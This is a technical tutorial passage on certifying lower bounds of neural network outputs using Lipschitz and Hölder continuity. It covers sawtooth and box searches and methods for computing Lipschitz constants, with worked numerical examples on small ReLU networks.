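# Certified lower bounds on neural network outputs from Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

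## What it means to bound a network's output from below

Neural network verification is the area of computer science that aims to prove what a trained network will do on a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. Interest in it grew once researchers found that an image classifier with an excellent test record can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. These errors are a nuisance in a photo-sorting service, but they are a reason to want more than a good test record for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

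One family of verification methods needs relatively little knowledge of the network. The user evaluates the network at a finite number of inputs and combines the results with a limit on how fast the output can change between inputs. This gives a certified lower bound, a number that the output cannot go below anywhere in the input range. The limit on the rate of change takes one of two standard forms, Lipschitz continuity or Hölder continuity.

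### The function, the input set and the margin

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the network is a function f from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel values and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Because the same input always gives the same scores, we can ask for the minimum of an output over a set of inputs, just as we can for x² − x between 0 and 1.

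That set, called the input set, is usually a box, meaning that each input coordinate can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. For images, the obvious box lets each pixel value move up or down by a small amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems for one large image network in which the box lets anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values vary.

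Pixel boxes are a poor way to describe many changes to real images. Rotating a photograph by five degrees moves every edge in it, so some pixels change from black to white, and a pixel box wide enough to contain the rotated photograph would also contain a lot of meaningless noise. The alternative is to keep one photograph fixed and use the parameters of the change as inputs. The function then takes a rotation angle, a scale factor and two shifts, produces the altered image, and passes it to the network. Its input set is a four-dimensional box. The competition includes a similar setup, with an image generator placed in front of a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined function takes four numbers (the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings), and the image is only an intermediate result.

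A classifier has many outputs, while a lower bound concerns one number. The margin function supplies it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, a collection of test problems for verifiers, define it for an input whose correct class is y as

h(x) = the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_i(x) over all classes i other than y.

Suppose a road-sign classifier is shown a stop sign and gives "stop" a score of 5.1, "yield" 4.1 and "speed limit" 0.3. The margin is 5.1 − 4.1 = 1.0. A negative margin means that some wrong class scores higher than the right one.

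The minimum of h over the input box is positive exactly when no input in the box changes the class. If the minimum is positive, the correct class y scores higher than every rival at every input, so the network always outputs y. Conversely, if y scores strictly higher than every rival at every input, then h is positive throughout the box. Because h is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, h attains its minimum at some point in the box, so the minimum is positive too. Without continuity, h could be positive everywhere and still take values arbitrarily close to zero. Ties count as failures under this convention.

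In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) reverse the problem and look for the maximum lead that any class has over the correct one. They define the network as safe if this maximum is at most zero. As printed, the maximum includes the correct class's lead over itself, so it can never drop below zero and doesn't show how far ahead the correct class is. Excluding the correct class, as Zhou and colleagues do, fixes this.

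The same method works outside classification. If an output must stay between two limits, the margin is its distance to the nearer limit, with a negative sign when the output is outside the limits.

### The minimum and the two bounds around it

Write m for the true minimum of the margin function over the input set. Nobody knows m in advance, and for a network of any size nobody can read it off the weights. What people can compute are numbers on either side of it:

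certified lower bound ≤ m ≤ lowest value found so far.

The right-hand inequality is trivial because the value of h at any input in the set is at least the minimum m, so every evaluation gives an upper bound. The left-hand inequality requires a proof that covers all the unevaluated inputs. The gap is the difference between the two computed bounds.

A certified lower bound above zero proves that the class never changes. If the lowest value found is zero or less, the input that produced it is a counterexample. Otherwise the question remains open. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same rule to its own pair of bounds and returns an inconclusive verdict when zero lies between them. A small gap between the two values is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verdict. A lower bound of 0.1 and a lowest found value of 0.9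 prove the property, even though the minimum m could lie anywhere between them, while values of −0.01 and 0.01 leave it undecided.

Testing and gradient descent give only upper bounds on the minimum margin. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves back into the box whenever it steps outside. It is run from many random starting points because a network's margin function has many local minima, and each run settles in one near its start. Even a run that reaches the true minimum gives no evidence that it has done so. Ruan and colleagues point out that when such an attack fails to find an adversarial example, this does not establish that none exists.

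A failed attack does not prove that a network has no counterexamples, even if the attack is extensive. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 input values each, to misclassify ten planted inputs per network while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In one network, whose boxes extended 0.5 in each direction, a counterexample lay on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified input. The networks were built to make counterexamples hard to find, so this count does not estimate how often attacks miss them in ordinary networks.

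Testing more inputs would not change this in principle, because for any finite list of inputs and margins, some continuous function matches all of them and still falls below zero somewhere in between. Ruling out such a drop requires a further fact about h, such as a limit on its steepness.

### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. *FAME* (2026) describes the usual way a sound method fails to be complete: its bounds are correct but too loose to prove a true property, so the verifier returns "don't know". An attack that reports "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample is unsound, but any counterexample it does find can be trusted, since anyone can run the network on that input and check.

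Soundness matters more than completeness for a certificate, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect verdict loses 150. Even a complete method often returns no verdict because it runs out of time.

A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its code contains errors. Zhou and colleagues found that a software library used by two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, contained a wrong assumption about average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image by its mean. On one network, each tool, in one of its two modes, reported all nine test properties as proven, although every property had a known counterexample. The library's developers have since fixed the error. In the 2026 competition, eight of thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as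 incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. Among these eight, the number of such results ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early work in progress.

Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a borderline input counts as a counterexample can depend on how the network is executed. A lower bound that exceeds zero by less than the rounding error is proven for the mathematical function but may not hold for the program.

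### Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

The margin function is Lipschitz continuous on the input set if there is a number L such that, for every two inputs x and x′ in the set,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The condition means that a straight line between any two points of the graph is never steeper than L. If L satisfies the condition, so does every larger number, and the best constant is the smallest number that satisfies it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reserves "the Lipschitz constant" for this smallest value, while Ruan and colleagues apply the term to any valid one. Any valid constant is enough for a certificate, but a needlessly large one makes the certificate weaker.

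For a differentiable function on a convex set such as a box, the best constant for ordinary straight-line distance is the gradient's largest length on that set, a standard result restated in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). A global constant holds for all inputs, while a local constant holds only on a stated part of them and can be far smaller, because the function may be much flatter there. Self-attention, the layer at the centre of language models, gets steeper as its input grows, so it has no finite global constant, but the review collects explicit local constants for inputs confined to a ball.

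The constant also depends on the norm used to measure distance. Suppose each of 150,528 input values may move by up to ε, so that the possible inputs form a box. Under the maximum norm, which records only the largest change in any coordinate, every point of the box is within ε of the centre. Under the Euclidean norm, the corners are about 388ε away, because the square root of 150,528 is about 388. If h is the value of one pixel, its best constant is 1 in both norms, so the maximum norm limits its fall to ε, which is exact, while the Euclidean norm limits it only to 388ε. If h is the average of all the pixels, the two limits agree, because the Euclidean constant is smaller by the same factor. Combining a constant from one norm with a radius from another gives a meaningless number. For geometric parameters, the constant also depends on the units: it is about 57 times as large for an angle in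 radians as for the same angle in degrees.

Hölder continuity relaxes the condition. It asks for a number H and an exponent a, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ H · ‖x − x′‖ᵃ.

When a = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller exponent allows the function to be infinitely steep at a point, but still doesn't allow it to jump.

The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the difference. Between 0 and t its average slope is √t / t = 1/√t, which is 10 at t = 0.01, 100 at t = 0.0001, and beyond any limit as t shrinks. No L can work. But for x ≥ x′,

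(√x − √x′)² ≤ (√x − √x′)(√x + √x′) = x − x′,

and taking roots gives √x − √x′ ≤ (x − x′)^½. So the square root is Hölder continuous with H = 1 and exponent 1/2. On the shorter interval from 0.01 to 1 it is Lipschitz after all, with constant 5, which is a local constant in the sense above. The weaker condition earns its place in verification because some search methods lay a many-sided box out along a single line, and a Lipschitz function of the box can become merely Hölder as a function of position on that line.

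### A certificate from one evaluation

The simplest certificate uses one evaluation. Let c be the centre of the input set and r its radius, the largest distance from c to any point of the set in the norm that goes with L. Applying the Lipschitz condition to c and an arbitrary input x gives

h(x) ≥ h(c) − L · ‖x − c‖ ≥ h(c) − L · r.

The right-hand side, the value at the centre minus L times the radius, is a certified lower bound. With a central margin of 1.0, as for the stop sign, and L = 4, the bound is 1 − 4r, which is positive for every radius below 0.25. At r = 0.3 it is −0.2, so one evaluation and this constant cannot rule out a counterexample, though none may exist. The natural remedy is to evaluate the network at more points and combine their bounds. The Hölder version replaces Lr with Hrᵃ. With the same margin, H = 4 and a = 1/2, the bound is positive for radii below 0.0625.

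*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the certificate with a separate constant for each wrong class, which can give a much larger certified radius. Suppose L = 4 holds only for the lead over "yield", while the lead over "speed limit" is 4.8 at the centre and has constant 12. Treating the margin as a single function with constant 12 certifies radii below about 0.083. Bounding the two leads separately gives 0.25 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the certified radius is still 0.25, the smaller of the two.

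Both the soundness of the certificate and the radius it covers depend on L. If the smallest valid constant were 10, the margin could reach zero at a distance of 0.1, yet the certificate computed with L = 4 would still certify a radius of 0.2. With a valid but much larger L of 400, the certificate would be sound but would cover a radius of only 0.0025.

Standard feed-forward layers (convolutional and fully connected layers with the usual activation functions, pooling and softmax) are Lipschitz on bounded inputs. A composition of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so any network made of these layers has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. Finding a usable constant is difficult. Global constants are often much too loose, and *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) concludes that certifying the exact global Euclidean constant remains intractable, in the sense of parameterized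 complexity theory, even for the simplest networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

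## Building the lower bound from evaluations and a constant

One evaluation at the centre certifies an input set only if the set is small or the function is fairly flat. The standard way to combine many evaluations is the Piyavskii-Shubert method from global optimisation, the study of how to find the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. Piyavskii and Shubert each published it in 1972. Ruan and colleagues built their verification tool DeepGO on it, and *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same search to networks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the method with the signs reversed to bound the error in an approximation of how pixels change when a camera moves.

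### The sawtooth in one dimension

Suppose the input set is an interval, as when a photograph may be rotated by any angle between two limits and nothing else changes. Let w(x) be the margin at x, and let K be the constant that the user supplies to the search. Unlike L, which denoted a valid Lipschitz constant, K may be too small.

If K is valid, an evaluation at y shows that the graph of w cannot pass below

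w(y) − K|x − y|.

Plotted against x, this is an upside-down V whose tip touches the graph at y and whose sides fall away with slope K. With two inputs the same formula describes a cone, and the name serves for one input too. After several evaluations, w must lie above all the cones, and therefore above whichever is highest at each x:

H(x) = the largest value of w(y) − K|x − y| over all trial points y.

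The graph of H looks like the edge of a saw, with a peak at every trial point and a downward tooth between neighbouring points. The value of H at the tip of the lowest tooth is the lower bound on w.

To find a tip, take two neighbouring trial points a < b. Between them, the cone from a is the falling line w(a) − K(x − a), and the cone from b is the rising line w(b) − K(b − x). More distant cones don't matter here. A cone from a point to the left of a has height at most w(a) by the time it reaches a, because K is valid, and from there it runs parallel to a's line or along it. Setting the two lines equal and solving for x gives the position of the tip:

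x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K).

This is the midpoint, shifted towards the end with the lower value. At the tip both lines have the same height, so that height is also their average. In the average x cancels, which leaves the depth of the tooth:

(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

The search first evaluates w at both ends of the interval. It then repeatedly evaluates w at the tip of the lowest tooth, which splits that tooth into two. Lera and Sergeyev (2013) write out these steps in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions* and break ties by choosing the leftmost tooth.

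Suppose the old tip is at c, at depth z, and a new trial there gives the value w(c). The line descending from a reaches z at c, so K(c − a) = w(a) − z. Substituting this into the depth formula gives (z + w(c))/2 for the tip of the new left tooth, which is halfway between the old tip and the new value. The same calculation gives the same depth for the right tooth.

No better lower bound can be derived from the same information. H never changes faster than K allows and equals w at every trial point, so given this information, w could be H. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) makes this point for the mirror-image problem of finding a maximum.

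### An example with three evaluations

Take the function

w(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

on the interval from 0 to 1, where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is a common activation function, and w is a complete network with one input and two hidden units. It falls with slope 2 from 1.4 at x = 0 to its minimum of 0.2 at x = 0.6, then rises with slope 1 to 0.6 at x = 1. The smallest valid constant is 2, so let K = 2.

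At the two ends, w is 1.4 and 0.6. The single tooth between them has depth (1.4 + 0.6)/2 − 2·1/2 = 0, which is not quite enough to certify that w is positive. Its tip is at 1/2 − (0.6 − 1.4)/4 = 0.7. There w is 0.3, and both new teeth end halfway between 0 and 0.3, at 0.15. Three evaluations are therefore enough to prove that w is positive on the whole interval, though none of them was at the minimum.

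If the search carries on, it proceeds as follows.

| Evaluations so far | Latest trial point | Value there | Lower bound | Lowest value found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |
| 6 | 0.60625 | 0.20625 | 0.1875 | 0.20625 | 0.01875 |
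| 7 | 0.64375 | 0.24375 | 0.196875 | 0.20625 | 0.009375 |

The fourth evaluation leaves the bound unchanged because two teeth were tied at 0.15 and the search had split only one of them.

A looser constant requires more evaluations. With K = 4, the third trial is at 0.6, where w reaches its true minimum of 0.2, but both teeth of the lower bound still reach down to −0.4. The search needs four more evaluations, seven in all, to prove that w is positive.

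### Why the bound is valid and why it converges

Because K is valid, w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y| for every x and every trial point y, so each cone lies on or below the graph of w. H(x) is the height of the highest cone at x, so H(x) ≤ w(x) everywhere. If w takes its minimum m at x*, then the lowest value of H is at most H(x*) ≤ w(x*) = m. This argument holds for any number of evaluations at any locations, so the bound is valid at every step and the user can stop the search at any time.

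A new evaluation never lowers the bound, because it adds a cone to the set over which H takes the maximum. H therefore rises or stays the same at each x, and so does its minimum.

A sequence that never falls and stays below m has a limit, but the limit could be less than m. Ruan and colleagues move directly from "increasing and bounded above" to "converges to the minimum", and they complete their proof by assuming that the trial points eventually fill the interval, but the points need not fill it. In the example, the cone from 0 coincides with the graph up to 0.6, so H is at least 0.2 there. The lowest tooth is below 0.2, so no trial point ever lands between 0 and 0.6.

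The result is still true, and Bouttier and colleagues prove it from the spacing of the trial points. Let l be the lower bound and u the lowest value found, and suppose that, for any given ε > 0, the gap u − l is still larger than ε. The next trial point is where H equals l. At every earlier trial point y, H is at least w(y), which is at least u, so H differs by more than ε between the new point and any old one. But H is a maximum of functions with slope K, so it cannot change faster than K, and the new point must be more than ε/K away from every old one. An interval of length 1 has room for fewer than 1 + K/ε points that far apart. After finitely many evaluations the gap must therefore be ε or less, and since m lies between l and u, both are then within ε of m.

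*Index Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization with Multiextremal Constraints* (2011) excludes the case where K equals the true constant, because the next trial point could then coincide with an old one. Such a repeat is harmless if the search stops when the gap closes. A tip can coincide with an old trial point a only if the tooth's depth equals w(a). If that tooth is the lowest, the lower bound equals the function value w(a), so the gap is zero.

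### What goes wrong when K is too small

If K is below the true constant, the first step of the validity proof fails, because some cones cut through the graph and H can lie above w. The other arguments still hold, so a new cone cannot lower H, H cannot change faster than K, and trial points cannot be too close together. The search therefore closes the gap as usual and can return a wrong answer without warning.

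For the same w with K = 1, the ends again give 1.4 and 0.6. The tooth between them reaches its lowest value, 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, at 0.9, where w is also exactly 0.5. The gap is therefore zero after three evaluations, and the search reports a minimum of 0.5, although the true minimum is 0.2. If we subtract 0.3 from the whole function, the search visits the same points and reports a minimum margin of 0.2, although the margin at 0.6 is −0.1. It has wrongly certified an input set that contains a counterexample.

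Checking the slopes between trial points would not have caught this, because the steepest slope between any two of the three points is exactly 1. Only a slope steeper than K proves that K is too small, and the formula for the tip then gives a point outside the interval. Estimating K from sampled slopes, a common practice when no proved constant is available, has the same basic weakness.

### Stopping at the first verdict

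A verdict depends only on the sign of the minimum, so the search can stop once it has a certificate or a counterexample. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022), a method for verifying networks used as controllers, adds both stopping rules to its search but counts a margin of exactly zero as safe.

For a counterexample, we can subtract 0.25 from w, which lowers the minimum to −0.05. Shifting a function up or down doesn't move the trial points. The first three evaluations give 1.15, 0.35 and 0.05, and the fourth, at 0.625, gives −0.025. The search can stop there, with the lower bound still at −0.1.

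The search reaches a verdict by the time the gap falls below |m|. If m is positive and the gap is smaller than m, then l > u − m ≥ 0, which gives the certificate. If m is negative, the same reasoning puts u below zero. If m is exactly zero, the search may never end, so it needs a tolerance or a time limit, and it returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit.

Finding the exact minimum can take far more evaluations. Even for w, whose minimum is a sharp corner, the gap never closes completely with K = 2, although it shrinks by a factor of four with every two further evaluations. For flat functions, the gap shrinks much more slowly. Suppose the margin is 0.2 everywhere and K = 2. Each tip is then at the midpoint of its interval, so the search keeps halving intervals, and the tip in an interval of width d has height 0.2 − d. After nine evaluations, all the intervals have width 1/8 and the bound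 is 0.075, which proves that the margin is positive. Reducing the gap to 0.001 requires every interval to have width 1/1024, which takes 1,025 evaluations.

The first evaluation of the constant function found its minimum, and the rest served only to prove that it was the minimum. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) uses the same example to distinguish finding a good value from certifying it. A flatter function makes it easier to find a point near the optimum but harder to rule out a narrow dip between trial points.

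How much the search saves over an evenly spaced grid also depends on the function. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) repeats an earlier result that no other method guarantees a smaller worst-case error, and concludes that the search is superior to a uniform grid. For w, the search brings the gap below 0.0025 in nine evaluations, while a grid that guarantees this in advance for K = 2 needs 401. On a constant function, however, the search's own trial points form a uniform grid each time it finishes a round of halving.

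When the only aim is a certificate, the lowest tooth need not be split first. Every tooth that reaches zero or below must eventually be split, at a point determined by its two ends, so any order leads to the same set of evaluations. The order matters when a counterexample exists, or when the user may run out of time and wants the best bound so far.

### Boxes in several dimensions

With several inputs, the formula for H still works if |x − y| becomes the distance between two points, and the proofs of validity and convergence carry over. The difficulty is finding the lowest point of H.

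The constant function shows why. At each x, the highest cone belongs to the nearest trial point, so H is lowest at the point of the box farthest from its nearest trial point. To find that point, we have to divide the box into a Voronoi diagram, in which each trial point's territory consists of the places nearer to it than to any other trial point. When the function's values differ, the borders shift away from the trial points with higher values. On a line, each territory has at most two neighbours, and a tip is where two straight lines cross. In d dimensions, a tip inside the box is typically where d + 1 cones have equal height, and a new trial point's territory can border many others. Bouttier and colleagues note that computing a Voronoi diagram takes time exponential in the dimension. According to Bachoc and colleagues, researchers believe that the running time of the full method after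 n evaluations grows at least like n to a power proportional to d, in addition to the time spent evaluating the function.

The usual way round this is to give up on intersecting cones and divide the input set into smaller boxes. For each box with centre c and radius r (half its diagonal, in Euclidean distance), the single-evaluation certificate gives the lower bound

w(c) − K·r.

The minimum over the whole set lies in one of the boxes, so the lowest of these bounds is valid for the whole set. Entesari and colleagues repeatedly take a box with the lowest bound and cut it across its longest edge, which shortens the diagonal the most. They also discard any box whose bound is above the lowest value found so far, since the minimum cannot be in it. A constant K that is valid on the original box is valid on every part of it, so they compute it only once.

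This search also converges. If the box with the lowest bound has radius ε/K or less, that bound is at least w(c) − ε, which is at least u − ε, so the gap is at most ε. While the gap exceeds ε, the search therefore splits only boxes with radius above ε/K, and repeated halving produces only finitely many of those.

The bound for a new box can be worse than the bound for the box it came from. For example, a unit square has a radius of about 0.707. Cutting it in half gives two rectangles, each with a radius of about 0.559 and a centre 0.25 away from the square's centre c. If w falls at the full rate K from c to one of the new centres, the bound for that half is w(c) − 0.809K, compared with w(c) − 0.707K for the whole square. The old bound still holds on every part of the square, so Entesari and colleagues keep the larger of the old and new bounds for each half, and the overall bound never falls.

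Bachoc and colleagues analyse a closely related method, a certified version of the DOO algorithm. On a cube with distance measured in the maximum norm, it can split each selected cube into 2^d equal cubes. With four parameters, each split then requires 16 new evaluations, compared with two for halving. In any fixed dimension, the bookkeeping for n evaluations takes time of order n log n.

Boxes need more evaluations because each box uses only the cone from its own centre and ignores neighbouring cones, which may be higher. On the one-dimensional example with K = 2, the box method starts with a bound of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 from the midpoint and needs seven evaluations to reach the bound of 0.15 that the sawtooth reached in three. Bouttier and colleagues conjecture that simplifications of this kind multiply the number of evaluations by a substantial constant factor. DeepGO instead nests one-dimensional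 searches, one for each input.

If a function's gradient also changes at a limited rate, a parabola can replace the cone, which gives a better bound on small boxes because the error shrinks with the square of the radius. Lera and Sergeyev do this in one dimension. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) combines a gradient-based bound with one that doesn't use gradients, and reports that the gradient-based bound becomes tighter towards the end of the search. The parabola bound generally doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, as it does at 0.6 in the example.

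## Constants proved from the network itself

The searches described so far give a proof only if the constant K is valid. A proved constant comes from the trained weights, and the methods for computing one range from a few multiplications to searches that may never finish. Two small networks are enough to compare them. The first is the earlier example,

w(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6),

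whose true constant is 2. The second has one sign changed:

v(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

It falls with slope 2 until x = 0.6 and with slope 1 afterwards, so its true constant is also 2.

### Multiplying the layer norms

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor A and the next by at most B, applying both stretches them by at most AB. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the smallest Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. Adding a bias doesn't change distances, and ReLU has constant 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid constant for a ReLU network on the whole input space. For other activations, we multiply by their constants too.

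In w, the first layer's matrix is the column (−1, 1), with norm √2, and the second layer's is the row (2, 1), with norm √5. The product of the norms is √10, about 3.16. It allows for the worst case, in which the first layer's output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most. The product is larger than necessary for w because (−1, 1) and (2, 1) are far from aligned. In a deep network, every pair of neighbouring layers can add an excess factor of this kind.

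With K = √10, the first tooth of the sawtooth search on w reaches down to −0.58. After three evaluations, the lower bound is about −0.18, compared with 0.15 for the true constant. The search needs five evaluations instead of three to prove that w is positive.

Using too large a constant for the activations makes the product larger than necessary. Luo and colleagues show that the exact constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, while some earlier papers gave 1 for each. The value 1 is a valid upper bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it inflates the product by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

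Virmaux and Scaman introduced SeqLip in 2018 to reduce this loss in ReLU networks. It splits the network at its activation layers and, for each one, looks for the on/off pattern of neurons that gives the neighbouring matrices the largest combined norm. For w, the four patterns give slopes of 0, −2, 1 and −1, so the result is 2, which is exact. For v, they give 0, −2, −1 and −3, so the result is 3, which is too large because no input switches both neurons on. SeqLip gives a proved constant only when it covers every pattern or bounds the ones it skips, since a partial search can miss the largest norm and return a number below the true constant. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion patterns, so for wide layers SeqLip is useful in practice as an estimate.

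### Training for a small product

The norm product depends on how the weights represent the function. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c, we can rewrite 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) as √2·ReLU(√2·(0.6 − x)). The two layers of w then have matrices (−√2, 1) and (√2, 1), each with norm √3, so the product falls from 3.16 to 3 while the function stays the same. Rescaling the neurons cannot reduce it further. Training that penalises the product can produce such rescalings and can also change the function to one with a smaller constant.

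Globally-robust networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, build the norm product into the classifier. They add an output that means "not certified", whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the winning class, within the required radius. Training therefore rewards a correct answer only if its lead is large enough to certify.

In some architectures, the product of the layer norms equals the true Lipschitz constant. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a product of such matrices has norm exactly 1. ReLU does not preserve length, because it sets some components to zero, but GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups, only reorders them. If every hidden layer combines a square orthogonal matrix with GroupSort, a single output's gradient has the same length at almost every input, and the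 product is exact. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, gives two reasons for growing scepticism about ReLU in such networks: ReLU networks with norm limits on each layer cannot approximate some functions, and their gradients can shrink as depth grows.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) uses the fact that the slope of ReLU between any two inputs lies between 0 and 1. For w, let d be the change in x between two inputs, and let e₁ and e₂ be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two hidden neurons. The first neuron's input changes by −d, so e₁ lies between 0 and −d, and therefore e₁² + d·e₁ ≤ 0. The same argument for the second neuron gives e₂² − d·e₂ ≤ 0. The change in w is 2e₁ + e₂.

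LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers that turn these inequalities into a limit on the output. Here the multipliers 2 and 1 work:

d² + 2(e₁² + d·e₁) + (e₂² − d·e₂) − ¼(2e₁ + e₂)² = (d + e₁ − e₂/2)² + e₂²/2.

The right-hand side is never negative, and the two bracketed terms containing the multipliers are never positive. Therefore d² is at least ¼(2e₁ + e₂)², so w changes by at most 2|d|. This proves K = 2, which is the exact constant.

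For larger networks, a computer finds the multipliers by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The method uses Euclidean distance and covers any activation whose slope lies between two known limits, including the sigmoid and tanh. The original version bounds the constant on the whole input space, and its matrix contains the weights but not the biases, so its bound must hold for any biases. With different biases, both neurons of v could be on at once, with a combined slope of −3, so the smallest constant that LipSDP can prove for v is 3.

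The main drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input and hidden neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe the running time as exponential in the network's depth. Standard solvers actually take time polynomial in the size of the matrix, but that time still grows quickly enough to make deep networks difficult. A faster version of LipSDP uses one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron, which raises the constant for w from 2 to about 2.08.

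Xu and Sivaranjani replace the large problem with a sequence of small ones, each involving the weights of only two consecutive layers, so computation time grows linearly with depth. Each stage produces a matrix containing the information about earlier layers that the next stage requires. For fixed multipliers, the small conditions together are equivalent to the large one. The bound can be looser, however, because the multipliers at each stage are chosen without taking into account any layers beyond the next. The most accurate variant uses a separate multiplier for every neuron, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a formula, which gives about 2.35 for w.

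Their method also computes a local constant for a ball of inputs, working through the layers in order:

1. Bound how fast each neuron's input can change as the network's input moves. For the first layer, this is the length of the neuron's row of weights.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre of the ball, and add and subtract that rate times the radius, to get a range for the neuron's input.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that range.
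4. Use these slopes to choose the layer's multipliers, and move on to the next layer.

On the ball with centre 0.3 and radius 0.2, the input to w's first hidden neuron lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the input to its second lies between −0.5 and −0.1. The first neuron is therefore always on and the second always off, so w is a straight line there. A ball with centre 0.8 and radius 0.1 gives a constant of 1. To use the method on a box, we can enclose the box in a ball, but the ball will include some inputs outside the box.

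The third step has to account for every slope in the range. Xu and Sivaranjani give a shortcut for the largest slope of tanh that uses only the endpoint nearer to zero, and it fails when the range contains zero. For the range from −1 to 1, it gives 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. Their general rule, which takes the largest slope anywhere on the range, is correct.

Their tests include 20 randomly generated ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers, 10 to 60 neurons per layer and five inputs, on a ball of radius 1. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. As the ball shrinks, their constant approaches the norm of the network's derivative at the centre. The true local constant lies between the two, so their constant is nearly tight on very small balls.

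### Bounding the Jacobian over a box

The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its largest norm on a box is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network on that box. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between each consecutive pair, and only those slopes vary with the input.

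Interval arithmetic bounds this product in two passes. The forward pass sends the box through the network and finds a range for every neuron's input. For ReLU, a range above zero fixes the slope at 1, a range below zero fixes it at 0, and any other range leaves it between 0 and 1. The backward pass multiplies the matrices, using these intervals in place of the unknown slopes. On the interval from 0 to 1, the two terms of w contribute slopes in [−2, 0] and [0, 1], which sum to [−2, 1], so the constant is 2. The two terms of v contribute [−2, 0] and [−1, 0], which sum to [−3, 0], so the constant is 3.

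Fast-Lip (2018) applied this idea to ReLU networks, and RecurJac (2019) recursively tightened the bounds on individual Jacobian entries. In 2022, Shi and colleagues extended the idea with bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through both the network and the derivative calculation. These bounds suit a search over small boxes, because most neurons have a fixed slope on a small box. On a large box, most slopes may be undecided, and the interval result can exceed even the norm product. If two constants are proved for the same norm and region, the smaller one can always be used.

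Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, turn the interval Jacobian into a single constant by adding up the largest magnitudes in each row and taking the largest row sum. This constant goes with the maximum norm. For a certificate, it is often better to keep the coordinates separate. If Mⱼ is the largest magnitude of the derivative in coordinate j, and rⱼ is half the box's width in that coordinate, then

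h(x) ≥ h(c) − (M₁r₁ + M₂r₂ + …).

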